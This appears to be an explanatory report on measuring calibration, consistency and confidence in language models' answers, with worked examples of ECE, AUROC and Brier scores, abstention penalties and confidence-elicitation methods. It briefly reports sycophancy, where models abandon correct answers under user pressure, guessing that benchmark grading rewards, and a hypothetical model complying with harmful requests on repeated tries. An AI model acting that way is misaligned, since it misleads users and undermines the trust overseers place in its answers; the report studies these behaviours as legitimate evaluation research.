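# Calibration and Consistency of AI Models' Answers on Capability and Alignment Tests

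## What calibration and consistency are, and why an accuracy score hides them

This report covers language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is calibrated if it is right about as often as its stated confidence implies, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. It is consistent if it gives the same answer, or behaves the same way, each time someone asks it the same question. Developers usually publish an accuracy score, the percentage of test questions a model got right, which doesn't measure either property.

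What an accuracy score leaves out matters most to people who rely on a model without checking each answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They point out that an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random. In their view, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable on its own.

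### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average token for its Claude models at about three and a half English characters. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token it could write next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20%, about one run (one attempt by a model at one question) in five will produce the wrong city.

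The effects of these draws compound over a long answer. Many current models write pages of reasoning before giving a final answer, and one different token near the start can change everything after it.

The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. At temperature 1 the odds in the example stay at 80 to 20. At 0.5 they become about 94 to 6, and at 2 about 67 to 33. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer should never change, but sometimes it does. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this happens mostly because the load on the servers varies, which changes the rounding in the arithmetic. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's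 interface for developers rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

### Capability questions and alignment questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark, has 2,500 questions across dozens of academic subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the exam was designed to be harder because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

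Both of those exams consist of capability questions, which test what a model knows or can do and usually have a correct answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). One right answer is a performance, but competence requires reliable success, and a tester can learn little about that reliability from a single run.

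An alignment question tests what a model values, prefers, refuses or is disposed to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates appetite for risk with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A timid model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so only a model in between picks the best bet. More of an ability always helps on a task that needs it, but too much or too little of a tendency can do harm. Many alignment questions, such as those about contested moral matters, also have no answer key.

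The same question can test both capability and alignment. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) first scored models' answers to MMLU questions against the answer key, which measures knowledge. It also ran the questions as a conversation in which the user insists that another option is correct, and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer. This measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A good capability score is weak evidence that a model will behave well. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure resort to harmful tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the propensity to act safely.

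### Four properties of a model's answers

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of the 100 days when she gave an 80% chance of rain. If it rains on only 60, she is overconfident. For a language model, the forecast is its stated confidence, the percentage it writes when asked how sure it is.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. They lack confidence discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones (or, in this case, wet days above dry ones). A second forecaster, who announces 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one, has perfect discrimination but is poorly calibrated, since it always rains when he says 60% and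 never when he says 40%. His forecasts are still useful to anyone who has learned that 60% means rain.

The common measure of confidence discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, even though the model may then be very badly calibrated.

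Something close to this happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence: what a model states, how far its repeated answers agree, and what researchers can read from its internal activity. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for all three, with no statistically clear difference between the best and the worst. Yet agreement among answers had more than twice the "resolution" of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed much more between its low-confidence and high-confidence answers. (The three sources did not cover exactly the same questions, so the comparison is a little rough.)

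Consistency is how much a model's answers or conduct stay the same over repeated runs of the same question, regardless of its confidence. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a minute is consistent, even if it reads three kilos heavy. One simple measure, used in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), is the share of runs that give the most common answer. The paper asked models each value question five times, so four matching answers would score 0.8.

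Robustness to wording is how consistently a model gives the same answer when someone rephrases a question without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan"; an agent that can handle only one of these is no use to real customers. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to paraphrased value questions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. The benchmark tests how well models can stand in for human survey respondents, so being too consistent is a fault.

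### Two models, one score

Two models can both average 80% on a test of 100 questions and still differ in consistency. Model A gets the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong on every run. Model B has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of its earlier results, so its score varies by a few points from run to run. The average score hides this difference, but running each question five times would show it.

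| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on one run | 80% | 80% |
| Questions right in all five runs | 80% | about 33% |
| Questions right in at least one of five runs | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Score when the majority of five runs decides | 80% | about 94% |

Model B's chance of giving five right answers in a row is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.328. To win the majority vote, B needs at least three right answers out of five. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five right answers are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, and their sum, rounded only at the end, is 0.942. Model A gains nothing from the vote because when it is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer all five times.

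So the two models need different repairs. B gets every question right more often than not, so whoever runs it can raise its accuracy by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer. A needs new knowledge, a better method, or a person to take over the questions it fails. But A fails the same 20 questions every time, so once its users have found them, they can route around them. They can't do this with B, because its failures fall on different questions each time.

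*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) treats the same contrast in general form and shows that two runs per question are enough to tell these extremes apart. Model A is right on both runs for 80% of questions and wrong on both for the rest, while Model B is right on both for only 64% and right on exactly one for 32%. Liu also shows that when a model has a less than even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At a 40% chance, a majority of five is right only about 32% of the time.

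This can change which model looks better. In one of Liu's experiments, small language models judged whether a sentence answered a question. Phi-4-mini, run at a high temperature, trailed Llama 3.1-8B, run at a low temperature, by 0.86 percentage points on single answers. After five votes, Phi-4-mini led by 1.04 points.

Real systems can behave much like model A. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports results for 13 systems, each run three times on 1,273 four-option questions. Luna Decisions picked the same option all three times on every question it validly answered. It scored 89.08% on each run and got the same tenth or so of the exam wrong every time. Another system, JEV, scored between 87.98% and 88.30% and changed its choice on 24 questions. Its three choices matched on 98% of the questions, whereas they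 would have matched on at most 68% if JEV, like model B, had an 88% chance of answering each question correctly.

On alignment questions, the erratic model, B, can be the worse of the two, even though it was easier to repair on a knowledge test. Suppose the 100 questions are harmful requests and both models refuse 80% of the time. If a person makes each request five times, model A will comply with 20 of them, while model B will comply at least once with about 67. Nobody takes a majority vote over refusals when a single failure does the damage, so model B is much more dangerous here.

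### Consistent and wrong, erratic and calibrated

Calibration and consistency are separate properties, as the example shows once the models also state their confidence. Model A might state 99% confidence on every question, including the 20 it always gets wrong. It would be perfectly consistent but badly overconfident. Model B might state 80% on every question. It would be erratic but perfectly calibrated, and its users could predict how many answers would be wrong but not which ones. B cannot discriminate between its right and wrong answers from the question alone, because every question is equally hard for it. A's questions do differ in difficulty, so a better-informed version of A would state high confidence on the 80 it gets right and low confidence on the other 20.

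These properties do not have to improve together, so better calibration does not mean a model is more reliable in every respect. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, but consistency from run to run stayed low. Confidence discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks.

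An answer pattern is haphazard when it varies in a way that no relevant difference between the questions explains. Model B is haphazard because its answers change between runs of the same question. Model A could be haphazard too, even if its answers never change between runs. Suppose it always multiplies 17 by 24 correctly and always gets 17 by 26 wrong. Nothing about the two problems seems to justify the difference. By contrast, a model that refuses to name a lethal dose for a stranger but names it for a verified pharmacist is not haphazard, because who is asking is a relevant difference.

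*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test built by Google researchers, detects haphazard failures both between runs and between near-identical questions. Its 544 prompts are tasks most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants, each family based on a question that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated run and every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and one of the other models scored 18.6%.

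## How calibration is scored

To score calibration, a tester collects many answers and records the model's stated confidence in each, along with a 1 if the answer was right or a 0 if it was wrong. For example, suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five at 60%, of which two are right. Its accuracy is 80% on the first group and 40% on the second, so it is overconfident at both levels, though a real test would need far more than ten answers.

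### Reliability diagrams, ECE and AUROC

A reliability diagram plots confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and draws one point per bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The ten answers make two points below the diagonal, one at 90% confidence and 80% accuracy and the other at 60% confidence and 40% accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reprints two such diagrams for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by reward.

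Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance of the points from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the number in the whole test, and the sum runs over the bins. The gaps in the example are 0.10 and 0.20, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15.

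To compute AUROC, the measure of confidence discrimination, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and compares their confidences. As Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, define it, a tie counts as half:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, and the two are equal in 10. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 17/24, or about 0.71.

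Suppose a model gets six of the same ten questions right but gives 60% confidence for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of this problem in Qwen3-8B after training with a reward for good calibration. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model only shifted its stated confidence among a few high values that it used often.

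### The Brier score and honest probabilities

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. The model that always gives 60% confidence scores 0.24, which is slightly worse despite its perfect ECE.

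The squaring matters. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and states c. Its expected Brier score is then

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence c affects only the term (c − p)², which is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. So a model that is optimizing for a low score, or being trained to get one, does best by stating the honest probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

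Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. If a tester averaged the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model with an 80% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve its score. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%. ECE isn't strictly proper either, since a model can get a perfect score by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

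The Brier score also splits into three parts:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The tester groups the answers by stated confidence. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. Uncertainty is A(1 − A), where A is the overall accuracy, and does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

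| | Says 90% and 60% | Says 80% and 40% instead | Says 60% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.240 |

The middle column shows the original model with its confidences relabelled from 90% to 80% and from 60% to 40%. Relabelling removes the calibration error completely and requires only a record of past results. It can't help the model that always says 60%, because that model's confidence carries no information about which answers are right. Poor resolution is therefore a more serious fault than poor calibration, which is easier to repair.

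A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. Terven and colleagues warn that a lower score doesn't demonstrate better calibration, since resolution may have improved instead. The score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than anything in the table, but its confidence is just as useless for picking out its errors.

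### Bins, sample size and marking errors

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 82% confidence and gets 72 right, then gives 100 more at 88% and gets 98 right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, ECE is 0.10. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, all 200 answers fall in the bin from 80% to 90%. Mean confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 85%, so ECE is 0. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in another.

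Very narrow bins create the opposite problem, because the accuracy in a bin with few answers will differ from its average confidence by chance. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence every time has a true calibration error of zero, but its measured ECE will average about 0.097 on a test of ten questions and about 0.010 on a test of a thousand. If its confidences varied slightly around 80% and a tester split the thousand answers into 100 bins of ten, the measured ECE would rise back to nearly 0.1.

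A perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.14 on a test with five answers at 90% confidence and five at 60%, so the ECE of 0.15 in the worked example is not evidence of overconfidence. Two published ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same bins and the same number of answers. The Brier score can be computed without bins, but splitting it into parts requires them.

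Mistakes in marking also affect all of these measures. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) used automatic marks to choose rules for adjusting two models' stated confidence, then had people mark 141 of the answers right or wrong. The chosen rules scored better than the models' raw confidence when answers were marked by exact match with the answer key, but worse when people marked them. With a cutoff of 0.8 for accepting an answer, the chosen rules rejected about 57 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence did, and only about 8 more wrong ones.

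### Confidence in one answer, or in many runs

If a model says it is 80% confident, it may mean that the answer it has just given is probably right, or that it would answer the question correctly in about 80% of runs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement with the single outcome response calibration and agreement with the success rate capability calibration. Each has its own Brier score:

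Response Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Capability Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − μ)²

Here μ is the model's expected accuracy on a question, the share of runs it would get right if someone ran it without end. Yang and colleagues prove that the two scores differ by exactly the randomness of the model's own results:

Capability Brier = expected response Brier − average of μ(1 − μ)

Models A and B from the previous section show how the response and capability scores differ. A always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right, while B has an 80% chance on each. If both state 80% confidence on every question, each has an expected response Brier score of 0.16. But B's capability score is a perfect 0, because its true success rate is 80% on every question. A's capability score is 0.16, because its true success rate is 100% on 80 questions and 0% on the other 20.

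A pharmacist checking a model's answer about a dose needs response calibration, because she cares whether that answer is right and cares little how the model would do on another run. The ideal confidence is 100% if the answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Capability calibration suits decisions made before any answer exists, such as which model to use or how many runs to pay for. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability μ, the chance of at least one success in k runs, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

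The outcome of a single run is a poor guide to a model's chance of success. Yang and colleagues predicted Qwen3-8B's chance of at least one success in 64 runs on problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Predictions based on whether one run was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.0005 for predictions based on the measured success rate. A simple predictor trained on the model's internal activity had an error of 0.013 without using any finished answers.

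Knowing each question's success rate also helps to divide a fixed budget of runs among many questions. If a question's success rate is μ, then after k runs, one more run adds μ(1 − μ)^k to the chance of at least one success. A second run therefore adds 25 percentage points on a question with a 50% success rate, but only about 5 points at 95% and 1 point at 1%. In Yang and colleagues' test with the model gpt-oss-20b, even using the model's stated confidence to divide the runs worked better than dividing them equally.

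The drawback is that scoring requires many runs, because nobody can observe μ directly. Yang and colleagues ran each question 100 times to estimate it. Even then, the estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points on a question with a true success rate of 50%.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

None of these measures affects a model's score on a benchmark that counts only right answers. If the benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero.

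Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, after training meant to stop them. Developers compete on benchmarks, where a model that answers "I don't know" scores lower than one that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for expressing uncertainty. They argue that adding a few specialised tests for hallucination won't help much while the main leaderboards continue to reward guessing.

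They propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%.

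On the ten questions, right-or-wrong grading gives the model 6 points for answering everything and 4 for answering only the five on which it is 90% confident. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering everything scores 6 − 12 = −6, while answering only those five scores 4 − 3 = 1. This scoring also penalizes overconfidence. With a threshold of 50%, each wrong answer loses 1 point, and the model would also answer the five questions on which it claims 60% confidence, scoring 6 − 4 = 2. Since it gets only 40% of those right, it would have scored 3 by skipping them.

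This rule is closely related to the Brier score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like this one. The rule can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its score per question, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is (accuracy − Brier)/2. The Brier score therefore suits a tester who doesn't know how much a future user will mind a wrong answer.

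### Replies to the proposal

The arithmetic is undisputed, but it assumes that a model has an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right. Terven and colleagues point out that the rule creates an incentive but does not supply that estimate. When they trained Qwen3-14B with penalties for wrong answers, they found no consistent gain. A separately trained checker, which released or withheld each answer, did better on TriviaQA. The share of questions answered rose from 20% to 31%, and the error rate on answered questions fell from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another question set, the system with the checker still scored worse than one that never answers.

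Several groups have also found that existing models abstain too rarely when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) put 1,273 medical questions to 11 models under five penalty conditions, and no model ever abstained. GPT-4o did abstain more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where its abstentions rose from 5% to 21% when the penalty reached 100. But if a right answer earns one point, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, and GPT-4o still answered four questions in five. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports similar results on three tests of varying difficulty, one of them a subset of GPQA. Models answered almost every question, even where the best policy was to abstain often.

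Even when a model abstains, it may not be following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with the threshold written into the prompt. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, so the wording was affecting the models' behavior and the threshold was not. Larger models may do better. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, although GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure.

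These experiments weaken the idea that a tester can get models to abstain honestly just by asking. They don't refute the incentive argument, which concerns what developers train models to do. Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models already adjust to a stated threshold, and proposed the rule partly as a way to find out. A benchmark with penalties would also change which models rank highest, whether or not the models understood the instructions. *I-CALM* (2026) instead states the payoffs in the prompt when a model is in use, without changing benchmarks or training.

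The harder objection is commercial. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the Kalai paper, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. The academic Wei Xing replies in a ScienceAlert essay that users want a confident answer to any question, and that checking whether a model is sure enough takes much more computation than guessing. Penalties on benchmarks would remove one reason to build models that guess when uncertain, but a developer could still lose customers to a rival whose model always answers.

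## How a confidence figure is obtained from a model and improved by training

Every score in the previous section requires a confidence figure, which a language model doesn't supply by default. A tester can calculate the figure from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask the model for a number, run the question many times and count how often the answers agree, or train a predictor of the model's success. These methods can give very different figures for the same answer.

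### Token probabilities

For a multiple-choice question, the tester ends the prompt where the letter of the answer belongs and reads the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. If B has 70%, the model's answer is B and its confidence is 70%. This takes a single step of computation, less than the model needs to write a sentence, but it requires access to the probabilities, which the developers of closed models often withhold.

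Confidence is harder to measure when a model answers in free text, because the model assigns probabilities to particular wordings. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give 50% to "Canberra" and 40% to "It's Canberra", and only the sum shows that it is 90% sure of the city. Written reasoning causes a different problem, because a model that has just concluded in writing that the answer is B will give the letter B a probability near 100%, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

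In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic got around the wording problem by having a model propose an answer, asking it whether that answer was true, and measuring the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities were fairly well calibrated on a range of tasks, and they improved when the model could see several of its own attempts before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. That skill carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

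### Stated confidence

The tester can also ask the model to write a confidence figure from 0 to 100 beside its answer. This works with any model and any kind of answer, and it uses a few extra tokens.

The confidence a model states often carries little information about whether its answer is correct. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, collected stated confidence from 16 models released in 2024 and 2025, on six benchmarks. The average AUROC on each benchmark was between 0.49 and 0.54, which is about chance. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most of these models get wrong, the average ECE was 0.778 because the models nearly always stated high confidence in spite of their low accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found high stated confidence in three small reasoning models, which gave a figure below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses and mostly gave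 one of a few high numbers even when they were wrong.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives the same answer in nine runs out of ten, a tester can take 90% as the model's confidence in that answer. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but the tester has to run every question many times. Wu and colleagues used 30 runs.

When answers are free text, the tester first has to group them by meaning. Suppose ten runs produce "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. The most common wording accounts for 40% of the answers, but the most common meaning accounts for 80%. A second model usually does the grouping, and its mistakes directly affect the confidence figure. Wu and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to decide whether pairs of answers matched, and their experiments needed tens of millions of these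 decisions.

Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did in the same tests. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.58 on high-school statistics to 0.86 on arithmetic word problems. Agreement does not detect errors that a model repeats. Model A, the example from the first section, always gets the same 20 of 100 questions wrong. It gives the same answer every time to each of the 100 questions, so its agreement scores do not distinguish the 20 wrong answers from the 80 right ones.

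### Trained predictors

To train a predictor, a tester collects questions with known answers, records how the model does on each, and fits a formula that predicts success. The formula can use the model's outputs, such as its token probabilities, or its internal activity. A common choice is a probe, which combines the numbers produced by one layer of the model into a single figure. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, but running it takes very little compute.

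The simplest predictors only adjust an existing confidence figure, and some don't need an answer key. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the smaller model Gemma-3-12B as a reference to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. Like the relabelling in the previous section, such adjustments do little to improve confidence discrimination.

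### What later training does to calibration

A model is first trained on a huge body of text to produce a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training, and later studies disagree about how general this effect is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in Qwen3 models, which had lower ECE and higher AUROC after post-training at every size tested and with all three methods of estimating confidence.

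A model's calibration seems to depend partly on the kind of post-training it received. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, are remarkably well calibrated once answers are grouped by meaning. It explains that initial training and fine-tuning on sample answers both score the probability a model gives to each next token, using a rule that is strictly proper, like the Brier score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, does not use this rule. The paper compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version fine-tuned only on sample answers were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found poor calibration after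 DPO, in Olmo2-7B, and reduced it with further fine-tuning.

This can't be the whole explanation, because *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation* attributes Qwen3's gains to preference training as well as the other training stages. Written reasoning also affects calibration. According to *Trained on Tokens*, a model is calibrated only if it can predict, before it starts to write, how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. A model that has to work through a problem can't predict this in advance.

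### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Kadavath found that models trained to predict their own accuracy do so less well on new tasks, but this left open what the models learn. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy and checked what the predictions varied with.

They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option, so nobody had to sample answers. The researchers also measured how concentrated each model's probabilities were:

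Concentration = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, −Σ p log p. Concentration is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts it all on one option, whether or not that option is correct. Each model then learned to predict its accuracy from the question alone, through a probe and small changes to its weights. The test questions came from topics absent from training, such as ophthalmology for the medical set.

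Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of that gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number, since the researchers introduced the probe and the training together. On the academic and medical questions, the predictions followed concentration more closely than accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on the medical test had a correlation of 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy.

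In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). The held-out arithmetic topic, easy multiplication, closely resembles the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set. On academic and medical questions, the arithmetic-trained models' predictions also followed concentration. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions resembled concentration more and accuracy less the further a question was from the training data.

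Early in training, the models learned to estimate how settled their own answer was, and this worked on any subject. Later, they also learned how well they did on particular kinds of question, which did not transfer to other kinds. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, it could still detect how settled the answer was but lost most of its ability to track accuracy. The probe was therefore not simply copying the answer probabilities at the network's output.

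Confidence based on concentration can't reveal a consistent error. Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each. On both, it gives 97% probability to one option and 1% to each of the others, but its favored option is correct on the first question and wrong on the second. Concentration is 0.88 both times, so any confidence figure computed from it alone must be the same for both questions, even though accuracy is 97% on the first and 1% on the second.

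In the medical results, Qwen3.5-9B predicted high accuracy both on questions where its accuracy was near 100% and on many where it was near zero, because it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing, though it scored below that on many questions. That makes sense, because if a model gave its favored option less than a 25% chance of being right, another option would have a higher chance, and the model would favor that one instead.

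Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the model alone. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Concentration is still useful, especially in a competent model, because most of its settled answers are right. For the wrong ones, the results suggest an outside check using an answer key for questions very similar to those the model will face. The evidence comes from small models recalling facts, and reasoning might give a larger model more chances to notice a mistake.

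### Changing the context

Wu and colleagues use a measure called cross-contextual consistency (C3) to test whether a model's answer stays the same when irrelevant context is added. Another model, GPT-4.1, writes short sentences that are on the question's topic but don't bear on the answer. For example, it might add "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which record the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The tester collects 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then measures the distance between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. C3 is 1 minus that distance.

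The idea is that distracting sentences will change a model's answer if it is guessing, but not if it knows the fact well. Adding these sentences didn't change the models' average accuracy, which suggests that the sentences didn't reveal the answers. The table shows averages over the 16 models.

| Benchmark | AUROC: stated | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: C3 | ECE: stated | ECE: agreement | ECE: C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
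| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.722 | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.917 | 0.240 | 0.142 | 0.072 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.378 | 0.382 | 0.338 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.330 | 0.225 | 0.160 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.287 | 0.131 | 0.110 |
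| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.393 | 0.166 |

C3 did best on every benchmark. Its advantage in ranking over plain agreement was usually modest, but it cut ECE by more than half on SimpleQA. Rewording the question did slightly worse than repeating it unchanged on all six benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to rewordings that accidentally change the meaning.

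Wu and colleagues say that C3 becomes more informative as models grow. Their figures for Meta's Llama 3 models support this on some benchmarks but contradict it on others.

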